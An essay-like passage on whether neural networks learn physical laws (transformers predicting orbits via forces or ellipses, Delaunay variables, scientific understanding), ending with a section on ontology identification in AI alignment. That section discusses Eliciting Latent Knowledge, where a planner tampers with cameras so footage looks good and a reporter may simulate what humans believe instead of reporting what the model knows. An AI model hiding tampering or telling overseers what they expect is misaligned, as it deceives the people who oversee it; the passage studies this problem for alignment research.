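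In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more unified account of addition in three other mid-sized models. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, and propose that a model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum, much like adding angles on a clock face. A neuron that responds to one angle on a circle with a period of 10 would be active for every result with a certain last digit. Nikankin and colleagues' method could classify that neuron as a heuristic, even though it would be part of a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence for such periodic features but regarded it as only part of a more complex mechanism, so the two accounts are not fully reconciled.

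Later work adds evidence of a shared mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model first does ordinary addition (8 + 6 = 14) instead of calculating directly on a 12-month circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to these sums for months and for other cyclic concepts. A patchwork would probably have separate rules for each concept, so this reuse is the kind of result that a transfer test is designed to detect.

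Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that language models generally contain many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that this is "not necessarily a defect". A good answer may come from poor mechanisms, and other mechanisms may outweigh a sound one in determining the answer. If the same is true of networks trained on physics, Vafa and colleagues' transformer could contain a sound mechanism for gravity despite its poor force predictions, but its accurate orbit predictions don't establish that it does.

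## Orbital elements or forces in a transformer

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from the size, shape and timing of ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained those ellipses with a force. A network could predict positions the same way and fail every probe for force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues report that a transformer stores either forces or ellipses, depending on how many past positions it can use. For a planet bound to one star of fixed mass, the ellipse and the planet's place on it can encode exactly the same law as the force, although Liu and colleagues regard the force as the real physics.

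### Why the earlier network may have failed

Vafa and colleagues' transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Such a network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies beside bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that a linear map from the learned codes to positions had an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler test on sine waves, 128 bins gave a better map than 7,000 when data were scarce.

Binning positions also makes the force harder to detect. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,000 bins to cover 100 Earth–Sun distances (AU), so each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. In one of the paper's weekly steps, the Sun's gravity bends Earth's path from a straight line by 0.0141 AU, almost exactly one bin. Rounding errors in two successive positions can hide this bend completely, and it is even smaller for planets further out. A network given binned weekly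 positions should therefore benefit from using a long history.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and trained on squared distance. But when the network's predictions became its next inputs, small errors accumulated and often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. So they also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict from an imperfect history. In tests with 50 true positions followed by 50 generated ones, the continuous networks trained with noise outperformed the binned ones at every amount of training data, although without noise they could do worse when data were plentiful.

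*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) attributes the failure to the test instead. It repeats the orbital experiment and argues that the original training had produced a representation of the force, which fine-tuning then destroyed. Across the paper's experiments, linear probes on frozen networks reached correlations above 0.90 with physical quantities, while fine-tuning could reduce this to about 0.05. In the orbital case, the fine-tuned network discarded changing quantities such as speed and radius, and relied on constants such as mass. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a correlation of 0.90 accounts for only 81% of the variance. The network could have had a poor map of space and also been damaged by the test.

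### Two positions or a hundred

Since two successive positions are enough to fix a planet's state, Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network, and ran linear probes for two groups of quantities. The approximate R² values, taking the best layer for each quantity, were:

| Context length | Force (size and components) | Ellipse (axes and orientation) |
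|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At lengths in between, a longer context always made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder. The long-context network also predicted better.

Fitting an ellipse to many points is easier than it sounds. If the star is at the origin, every position (x, y) on an orbit, at distance r, satisfies

r = p − e_x x − e_y y,

where p sets the orbit's size and (e_x, e_y) its shape and orientation. This is linear in the three unknowns, so three positions determine them and a hundred let the errors average out. A rule that uses two positions has no such protection. It starts from the straight-line guess 2r₂ − r₁, and independent errors of size s in the two positions become an error of about 2.2s.

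The force score of 0.999 is also less surprising than it looks. Writing **r** for the position vector and **F** for the force per unit mass,

**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt) ≈ Δt² **F**.

The network's output is the first term and its inputs are the other two. If some layer contains all three in linear form, a linear probe can read off the force, whatever formula the network used. The score does show that the predictions are accurate, because it requires errors of only about 3% of the typical bend in the path. But the same combination of positions also gives the force when applied to the long-context network's predictions. Its lower probe score may mean only that no single layer contains all three positions in linear form.

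### From an orbit to an ellipse and back

Let μ be the gravitational constant times the star's mass, and take a planet much lighter than the star, moving in a plane. Its state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The energy and angular momentum per unit mass are

E = ½v² − μ/r and J = x v_y − y v_x.

For a bound orbit E is negative, and the ellipse's semi-major axis, half its long diameter, is a = −μ/(2E). The Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector,

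A = (J v_y − μx/r, −J v_x − μy/r),

points toward the orbit's closest point to the star. Its length is μe, where the eccentricity e measures how elongated the ellipse is. With μ = 1, a planet at (0.5, 0) with velocity (0, 1.732) has E = −0.5 and A = (0.5, 0), so a = 1 and e = 0.5.

The last number needed is the phase ℓ, which grows evenly from 0 to 2π between one closest approach and the next. Together with the direction ω of the closest point, this gives the orbital elements, and the law of motion becomes

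da/dt = de/dt = dω/dt = 0 and dℓ/dt = √(μ/a³).

To get back to the position, solve Kepler's equation, ℓ = u − e sin u, for the auxiliary angle u. It has exactly one solution because the right-hand side always increases with u. In axes that point along the ellipse, the position is

(a(cos u − e), a√(1 − e²) sin u).

Differentiating the position gives the velocity, and rotating by ω returns to the original axes. (*Kepler Orbit Reconstruction* outlines much the same steps for a comparison of neural networks.) In the example, ℓ and u both reach π after half a period, so the planet is at (−1.5, 0) and the force on it is 1/1.5², or about 0.44, toward the star.

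Liu and colleagues probed for a, A and the semi-minor axis b. These contain three independent numbers, since a and the length of A determine b. They don't specify where the planet is on the ellipse, but the network receives the planet's latest position as an input. The ellipse, the position and the direction of travel together determine the planet's complete state.

The force law itself is also present. Let f be the angle travelled since the closest point. Kepler's first law says that r = p/(1 + e cos f), and his second, equal areas in equal times, says that r² df/dt = J. Differentiating r twice gives

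d²r/dt² = J²/r³ − J²/(pr²).

Subtracting the centrifugal term J²/r³ from the radial acceleration leaves an inward acceleration of J²/(pr²). This is an inverse-square force for each orbit, but J²/p could still differ between orbits. Kepler's third law, that the square of the period is proportional to a³, makes J²/p the same number, μ, for every orbit. A network that had learned all three of Kepler's laws for one star would therefore have learned Newton's force around that star.

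### Delaunay's variables

The change of variables can also preserve the form of Hamilton's equations. The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay used the angles ℓ and ω, with the momenta

Λ = √(μa) and J.

The energy is then H = −μ²/(2Λ²). Both momenta are constant because H contains neither angle, and ω is constant because H doesn't contain J. The remaining equation is dℓ/dt = ∂H/∂Λ = μ²/Λ³, which equals √(μ/a³) as before.

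To show that this is a canonical transformation, take polar coordinates r and φ and define

S = Jφ + ∫ √(2μ/r − μ²/Λ² − J²/r²) dr,

with the integral starting at the closest point. The square root is the radial velocity dr/dt on the outward half of the orbit. A standard theorem says that a change of variables is canonical if the derivatives of one such function with respect to the old positions give the old momenta, and its derivatives with respect to the new momenta give the new positions. The first half holds by construction. For the second,

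∂S/∂Λ = (μ²/Λ³) × (time since the closest point) = ℓ

∂S/∂J = φ − (angle travelled since the closest point) = ω.

A circular orbit has no closest point, so ω and ℓ are undefined for it, much like the phase of a spring at rest. Their sum is still well defined, and A shrinks smoothly to zero as the orbit becomes circular, so a network that stores a, A and ω + ℓ avoids the problem. Both descriptions have to exclude orbits that fall straight into the star.

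### Where the two rules part

A claim about which law a network has learned needs to state the range of situations it covers. Yuan and Liu (2026) give an example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* Suppose a body is pulled toward a center with strength 1/r² under one law and r under another. If it starts at r = 1 with sideways speed 1, it follows the same circle at the same times under both laws, so even a perfect, endless recording of its motion would not show which law applies. Releasing the body from rest at r = 2 would distinguish them, because the initial pulls are 1/4 and 2. Yuan and Liu allow a model any internal representation, but require it to yield the law in physical coordinates over a region chosen in advance.

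For forces and ellipses, bound orbits around one star are a region where the two descriptions agree. Three changes take a planet outside it.

Forces have the clearest advantage over orbital elements when an orbit is unbound. With μ = 1, a planet at r = 1 escapes at a speed of about 1.414. Its semi-major axis is 25 at speed 1.40, 84 at speed 1.41, and infinite at the escape speed. Above that speed the path is a hyperbola, which needs different formulas. The force depends only on position, and bound planets have already passed through many of the same positions as an escaping one. A correct force rule learned from bound planets would therefore apply to escaping ones, although training does not guarantee that the network's estimate of the force ignores speed.

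A heavier star can reverse the advantage. Suppose all the training orbits have μ = 1 and we double the star's mass. A planet on a circular orbit at r = 1 then moves at speed √2, which is the escape speed for the old mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine the star's mass, so a network that uses only two and applies the force it learned will predict that the planet escapes. A network with a hundred positions can estimate the planet's orbital speed from them and continue the orbit correctly for any mass. If it instead relies on the old value of μ in Kepler's third law, it will keep the planet on the right circle but move it too slowly, completing only 71% of a turn in each true period.

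A third body adds a term to H that depends on the angles, so the elements Λ, J and ω are no longer constant. Delaunay's variables still work, and he developed them for such a problem, the Moon's motion around Earth under the Sun's pull. A network that fits one fixed ellipse to a hundred past positions would make wrong predictions. A force rule needs only one more force, but a network trained on a single star has no examples from which to learn how forces from two bodies add up. Vafa and colleagues omitted the pull between planets from their simulations because it is very small, so fixed ellipses were exactly right for their planets.

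### A curve-fitter or a physicist?

An early version of Liu and colleagues' abstract concluded that simple design choices decide whether an AI becomes "a curve-fitter or a physicist". They called the long-context network the curve-fitter and said it effectively memorised its training distribution. They speculated that a force-based network could predict situations unlike any in its training data, whereas a curve-fitter could not. The abstract on the ICML 2026 page no longer contrasts curve-fitters with physicists, although the lay summary there still says that the curve-fitting strategy "does not reflect the true physical mechanism".

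The label "curve-fitter" is a poor way to distinguish a transformer that uses orbital elements from one that computes forces, because it applies to both. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that neural networks in general are, taken literally, sophisticated curve fitters. He counts a pattern as real if a short description of it compresses the data and supports reliable predictions. An ellipse with a timing rule easily meets this standard, because it replaces a hundred positions with a handful of numbers and applies to orbits the network has never seen.

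Liu takes a similar view in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper. He says that people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that a network that continues ellipses still has a valid world model. He expects more varied tasks to favour Newton, because continuing an ellipse fails when the motion is chaotic. (One possible task is in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics* (2026), where forecasting models must predict what follows 512 steps of history.) Liu also presents the ellipse result as the explanation of Vafa and colleagues' network. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from networks with continuous coordinates and a single time step.

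No one appears to have published a repeat of the context-length experiment. The closest follow-up is by Christou and colleagues, who kept the bins and tried several additions to the training. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Their best version scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. As they note, this doesn't test how the force depends on mass, because the force points at the star however heavy it is. The results come from one pretraining seed, and the planets they added don't attract one another.

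### Stored or used

A probe can find the ellipse in a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. Liu and colleagues' probes also depended on choosing the right form of each quantity. Suppose a network stores the energy −μ/(2a) of orbits whose semi-major axes are spread evenly from 1 to 10. A linear probe for a would then have an R² of only 0.71, even though the energy determines a exactly. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by also probing for quantities such as 1/a and 1/r², but a network could store combinations that nobody thought to probe for.

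To test whether a network uses a quantity it encodes, a researcher has to intervene on the activations, as in an interchange intervention. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for networks trained to satisfy a known physical equation, by removing one component of the hidden state and measuring where the output changes. For an orbit, the researcher could run the long-context network on a planet circling at r = 1, then overwrite the stored ellipse with one that has a = 1.1 and its closest point at the planet's current position. At that point, a planet on the new ellipse would move √(2 − 1/1.1) = 1.044 times as fast as the circling planet. If the network uses the ellipse, its next predicted step should be about 4% longer, and if the ellipse is only a by-product, the step should stay the same.

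## Whether the law must be in a form humans recognise

Suppose the ellipse experiment works, and overwriting the stored ellipse changes the transformer's next step as expected. The network would be predicting orbits from orbital elements, perhaps without computing a force anywhere. Whether it has learned the law of gravitation, at least for bound orbits around one star, depends on which of these claims we mean:

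- **The network has the law.** This is a fact about the network, whether or not anyone has looked.
- **We can verify that it has the law.** This also depends on our tests and data.
- **We understand the law.** This depends on people's skills and background knowledge.

A network that encodes the spring in sheared variables has the law even if no probe finds it. We could also verify a law without understanding it, since a second network might learn a translation that works on every new state we try but that nobody can follow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a network that predicts well has the law.

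### The argument against requiring a familiar form

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Equivalent formulations state the same law.
2. A trained network may hold the law in any of them.
3. So failing to find the textbook form is no evidence that the law is absent.

Whether equivalent formulations state the same law depends on what "equivalent" means. If it means making the same predictions on a finite test, a patchwork of local rules could count as equivalent to Newton's law, and the premise that equivalent formulations state the same law is false. If it means agreeing about the structure of the world, North and Curiel would deny that even the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms are equivalent. The argument needs a standard between these, such as a translation that is invertible up to gauge and fits both the dynamics and the measurements over a stated range of situations.

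The philosophical dispute over mechanics does little to weaken the argument. Even if Curiel is right that mechanics is really Lagrangian, it would be odd to say that a physicist who knows only the Hamiltonian form hasn't learned how springs move. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that a network has learned the law if it has any formulation that gives the right motion throughout the stated range.

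Udrescu and Tegmark (2021), in *Symbolic Pregression*, give a strong version of the second premise. They trained networks to predict videos of a moving rocket from a few latent variables. They write that their design will by default find needlessly complicated variables because, among the relabellings that predict equally well, complicated ones vastly outnumber simple ones. They had to add penalties for nonlinearity and acceleration to get simple variables. But the "any" in the premise is too strong, because a network can use only relabellings that its layers can compute, and some designs, such as SciNet's, strongly favour familiar variables.

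The conclusion is also too strong, because a failed search is some evidence of absence if the search would often have succeeded had the law been there. Suppose we think it equally likely that a network has the law or lacks it. Suppose also that a probe for the textbook form succeeds on 40% of the networks that have the law and on 5% of those that don't. If the probe fails, the probability that the network has the law drops from 50% to

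0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%.

If the design favoured the textbook form so strongly that the probe would find it in 95% of networks with the law, a failed probe would lower the probability that the network has the law to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a failed probe can be much stronger evidence against the law's presence for some designs than for others.

### What a readable form is for

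A formula covers cases nobody has tested. Newton's m₁m₂/r² gives a force at every distance, so a physicist can see that the force grows without limit as r approaches zero, and can doubt the formula there. Someone has to run a network to find out what it predicts at a new distance. Udrescu and Tegmark write that simple laws tend to predict better than black boxes over long periods, which is why spacecraft navigation uses Newton's law rather than a neural network's approximation of it.

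In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) take up the philosopher Mario Bunge's argument that a theory that only relates inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. If such a theory fails, they say, researchers can only optimise it again. A wrong prediction arguably refutes a network just as it refutes a formula, but what a physicist can do next differs. If a pendulum formula fails because of air resistance, the physicist can add a term for drag. A network has no obvious place to add one, so someone usually has to collect new data and retrain it.

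*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that, in the longer term, AI-generated theories might not correspond to human concepts, just as a chess engine's calculations don't correspond to the concepts that human players use. Scientists could then need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them.

These are good reasons to want a readable law, but they concern what people can check and do, and don't show that a network lacks the law when its version is unreadable. Readability also doesn't guarantee truth. Shalyt and colleagues mention Ptolemy's optics, which described refraction well but rested on false assumptions about how vision works.

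### Intelligibility

The philosopher Henk de Regt has developed the best-known account of why scientists need theories they can work with. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues restate and extend it in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026). On the original account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. Intelligibility is the value scientists attach to the qualities of a theory, "in one or more of its representations", that make the theory easier to use. Intelligibility therefore depends on scientists' skills as well as on the theory.

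De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A physicist can see from dv/dt = −x that the spring always pulls the mass back toward the centre, and that the mass will overshoot and return. Hardly anyone could see this from da/dt = b − 3ab² + 3b⁵, one of the same spring's equations in sheared variables. But the theory needs only one intelligible representation, so it passes the test once someone has translated the sheared variables. The test is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way.

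After comparing nine disciplines, de Regt and his co-authors concluded that the original account was too restrictive, because researchers in fields such as neuroscience often build explanatory models without a general theory. Their proposed account requires an intelligible representation of the phenomenon instead of an intelligible theory. They also report that some astrophysicists understand a simulation by picturing how the system evolves, while others want a mathematical derivation. On this broader view, a physicist who could reliably predict what a trained network would do might understand the phenomenon through the network, without a formula.

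### The same explanation, understood differently

Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, argues that equivalent formulations can provide different understanding. He takes an explanation to consist of facts about the world. Equivalent formulations agree on those facts, so they give the same explanation, but they can differ in what a person needs to know to present it. If so, a network's form of a law may provide different understanding from the textbook's even when the two are equivalent.

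Hunt's main example is a coordinate that appears in neither the Lagrangian nor the Hamiltonian. For a planet at distance r and angle φ from its star,

L = ½(ṙ² + r²φ̇²) + μ/r and H = ½(p² + J²/r²) − μ/r,

where p is the momentum that goes with r, and J = r²φ̇ is the angular momentum. Since φ itself appears in neither, J is constant. In the Hamiltonian we can replace J by a number, which leaves a problem about r alone. In the Lagrangian φ̇ still varies, and substituting φ̇ = J/r² directly gives the J² term the wrong sign, so we would predict an inward push where there should be an outward one. The physics is the same, but someone using the Hamiltonian has one variable fewer to consider.

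Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens consists in knowing its explanation. A defender of this view could say that the two forms change only how we understand concepts such as L and H, not how we understand the planet's motion. Hunt replies that we can grasp an explanation only through concepts, so a significant change in the concepts also changes how we understand the motion. He excludes trivial changes of notation, such as writing V for 5. In *On the Value of Reformulating* (Hunt, 2025), he describes a significant reformulation as a plan for solving a problem with different inferences.

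Hunt's argument depends on the formulations being equivalent, and for mechanics he relies on Barrett's result for hyperregular systems. Someone who agrees with North or Curiel could say that one formulation explains the motion better. But if Hunt is right, insisting on the textbook form means insisting on only one of several ways to understand the law. We might even learn something useful from a network that stores a spring's energy and phase, because in those variables we can predict the distant future just by adding the elapsed time to the phase.

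### Must a machine be able to teach us?

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment, and say that scientists would still want to know how it makes its predictions. They apply de Regt's ideas to machines and propose two sufficient conditions for scientific understanding. A machine understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. It also understands if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

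In their test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understanding.

Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine which truly understands something should be able to explain it to people. They don't prove this, and because the ability to explain is a sufficient condition for understanding, a machine that fails the test may still understand. The test also doesn't suit a network that outputs only planetary positions, because such a network can't teach anyone but might still have the law. Krenn and colleagues are also sceptical of rediscoveries, because researchers who know the answer may build it into the representation without noticing.

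Later researchers disagree about whether people can always understand what a network has learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formulate the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that attempts to reverse-engineer networks can succeed only if this conjecture is true. Shalyt and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that AI systems use new mathematics which they can share with one another but can't explain to us. We might then have to recognise a discovery by how much it compresses the data. Shalyt and colleagues still maintain that physics needs explicit theories that experiments can refute. The known laws of physics are short, which is some reason for optimism, but they are only the laws that people were able to find and may not be typical.

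### A translation of bounded complexity

A middle position is that a network has learned a law if a translation of bounded complexity exists between its variables and the law's, whether or not anyone has found it. As before, the translation must fit the dynamics and the measurements over a stated range. If someone had to find the translation first, a network could count as having learned the law only once a researcher thought of cubing the velocity, even though the network itself had not changed. The complexity must be bounded because an unrestricted translation could do the physics that the network was supposed to have learned.

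Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* describes understanding as having a compact core of information and being able to generate from it whatever else one needs. This suggests that for a network to have a law, the network itself should generate the results, and the translator should only convert them into familiar terms.

It is harder to say where the bound should be. Suppose a network uses one of the very complicated relabellings that Udrescu and Tegmark warn about, but predicts correctly from every state. A tight bound would imply that it hasn't learned the law, which seems wrong. A more natural bound is the size of the network's input and output layers. We can translate a physical state into the network's variables by working out what the camera would record and running the input layers on that. Any relabelling the network uses therefore has a translation of about the size of those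 layers.

With such a generous limit, the middle position comes close to requiring correct predictions from every state in the range. The verdict then depends mostly on the chosen range, which should extend well beyond the training data because a patchwork is likely to fail there. This seems acceptable if the question is whether the network has the law, but a researcher who wants to verify that it does will usually need a simpler translation.

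### An ordered procedure for an unknown network

Before testing a network, the researcher should fix the reference law, the range of states, the acceptable error, the length of time and the limit on the translation. Choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to get the desired result. The tests can then follow this order:

| Step | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
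| 1. Compare invariants, such as periods, with the reference law | The network may have the law | It doesn't have the law over this range, if the mismatch exceeds the acceptable error |
| 2. Check that constants, step lengths and conserved quantities agree across slices | The tests found no conflict between local rules, though a shared rule may be wrong | The network doesn't apply one law of the assumed kind everywhere |
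| 3. Fit a conjugacy to the reference law and test it on new states | The two dynamics match on those states, within the error | Little, because the search may have missed the right relabelling |
| 4. Limit the translation and repeat the fit on untrained networks and wrong laws | If only the trained network and the right law fit, the match reflects what the network learned | The match in step 3 isn't evidence, but the network may still have the law |
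| 5. Search for a formula | People can read a candidate law and test it | The search found no short formula in the chosen vocabulary |

The first two steps can rule out a law without translating any internal variables, which is why they come first. Suppose a network is trained on pendulum swings of up to 60 degrees. A true pendulum's period is 1.07 times its small-swing value at 60 degrees and 1.37 times at 120. If the network gives 1.07 and 1.25, it may have the law up to 60 degrees but doesn't have it up to 120. The second step helps describe the error. If we calculate the strength of gravity from each of the network's periods, the 120-degree swing gives a value about 21% higher than the smaller swings do, although gravity should be the same for every swing.

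A network that passes both steps could still follow a different law that happens to share the tested properties, so the researcher then looks for a conjugacy. If the search finds none, the researcher tries a wider family of relabellings. A wider family also makes it easier for the translator to compute the physics itself, so the controls come next. If step 4 fails, a simpler translation may still pass. A researcher who stops after step 4 can claim to have verified the law over the tested range without being able to read it.

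Udrescu and Tegmark's rocket videos illustrate the last step. For an oscillator with ẍ = −4x and ÿ = −y, a formula search on the simplified latents returned ẍ = −(4/9)x and ÿ = −(1/9)y. Measuring time in units a third as long accounts for both changes, so the law is the same. A researcher who compared only the coefficients would have marked the result wrong.

A formula is also a substitute for the network, and Wetzel and colleagues warn that substitute models can be unreliable explanations of the original. The researcher should therefore run both from new states and see where they diverge. *Explainable AI* (2026) suggests accepting some loss of descriptive accuracy in exchange for mechanisms that generalise. This makes sense if the goal is a law of nature, but a formula that matches nature better than it matches the network is weaker evidence of what the network learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi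 set a stricter standard for explaining the network, requiring the explanation's intermediate steps to match the activations in each layer as well.

For unknown physics, there is no reference law to compare the network with. Wetzel and colleagues note that checking for a known concept is usually easy, while finding a new one is usually very difficult. Researchers can still compare the network's periods and equilibria with measurements and test for consistency across slices. A conjugacy between two independently trained networks would show that they learned the same dynamics, though both might contain the same error. If the last step yields a formula, it can serve as the reference law for further tests, preferably on new data.

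None of these steps tests whether people understand the law. To test this, a researcher could give physicists the formula and ask them, without calculating, what the pendulum will do if someone releases it from just below the top. They should be able to say that it will stay near the top for a while before it falls. If they can't, the formula may not be intelligible to them, but that isn't evidence that the network's encoding of the law is wrong.

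## Physics as a test of translating a stronger model's concepts

A physicist who can't interpret how a neural network encodes a pendulum's motion can still test the network's predictions by timing real swings. People who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves may have no such check. The system may represent the world in concepts they lack, in which case a goal or question stated in human terms may not correspond to anything inside it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the term ontology identification for finding how human concepts correspond to a model's. A model's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world.

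### A goal that no longer refers to anything

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used physics in an early statement of the problem. In its example, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined through the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the agent can't tell which states satisfy the goal.

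De Blanc proposes searching for a map from the new model's states to the old one's, and a second map back. Translating a state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The maps should also preserve what the agent's sensors would show. This is a looser version of a conjugacy that fits the measurements, with probabilities in place of exact states.

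De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to be at the right end. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The original goal therefore carried over unchanged. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given full value to the new second square and half value to the middle one, and we can't determine from the goal whether that is right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models.

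### A translator or an imitator

We could ask the model questions instead of translating a goal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to train a model to report what it knows. In the problem statement quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. The model "knows" about the tampering because it needs that fact to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

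The obvious solution is to train a reporter, a further network that reads the model's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers:

- A direct translator finds the relevant fact in the model's activations and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that.

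Suppose someone tapes a photograph of a resting mass over the lens of a camera that is filming a mass moving on a spring. The translator answers yes when asked whether the mass is moving, and the simulator answers no. The two agree on every training question that people answered correctly, so the training loss can't distinguish them on those questions. If people answered some training questions wrongly, the simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably help, since the translator may be more complicated if the model's concepts are very different from ours.

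In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano also gives the physical example of a model trained on video, which may learn where objects are and how fast they are moving because this helps it predict what comes next. He argues that eliciting knowledge only in "straightforward" cases like this, where there is little doubt about what the model knows, would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely.

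### Variables that any model must contain

Some concepts may be translatable whatever the other model looks like. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

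- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is temperature. Either of two separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other.

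If Λ is natural, any hidden variable M in the other model that satisfies mediation must determine Λ. In the exact case, redundancy means we can calculate Λ from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Mediation means X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know M, so the two results are also independent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so M fixes Λ.

The converse also holds. The other model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Λ to be a function of the hidden variable in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ, which is the redundancy condition. So among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents are guaranteed to have a translation.

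Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's result. Their theorem then implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

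Two film clips of a frictionless spring of known stiffness, shot at different times, each determine the spring's state at time zero. That state in turn determines both clips, so position and momentum together are a natural latent. A second model that accounts for the link between the clips must contain position and momentum in some form, perhaps as energy and phase or in sheared variables. The theorem does not limit how complicated the function between the two forms may be, and finding that function is the hard part of translation.

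Other objections concern the assumptions. A natural latent doesn't always exist. The two models must also agree closely on their predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that near agreement, by a common measure, isn't enough. Suppose there are two messages, each a million bits long. One model treats them as almost certainly identical and the other as almost certainly unrelated, but each gives the other possibility a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Only about 50 bits of evidence would convert one model into the other, yet the natural latent is roughly the whole message in the first model and nothing in the second. One can reply that a small piece of decisive evidence sometimes should change our concepts, but an overseer whose predictions nearly match the AI system's still has no guarantee that the system's concepts can be translated. According to *a robust natural latent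 over a mixed distribution is natural*, a latent that stays natural as the weights of a mixture change is approximately natural for each part of the mixture, which partly remedies the problem.

Adragna raises a different problem, which is that any data set contains a huge number of natural latents. A collection of dogs has one for "dog", but every subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs, also has its own. The theorem establishes which variables can be translated, but not which ones an AI system will learn or which ones people should ask about.

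### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best-known experiment on transferring a stronger system's concepts to people comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its activations, even though it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

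The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers took one continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected, then searched for a direction along which the preferred one scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For plans that avoid something, they instead required the preferred one to score no higher than the rejected ones. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero.

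To filter the candidates, the researchers first used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They kept a concept only if this student learned it faster from the examples than from random positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

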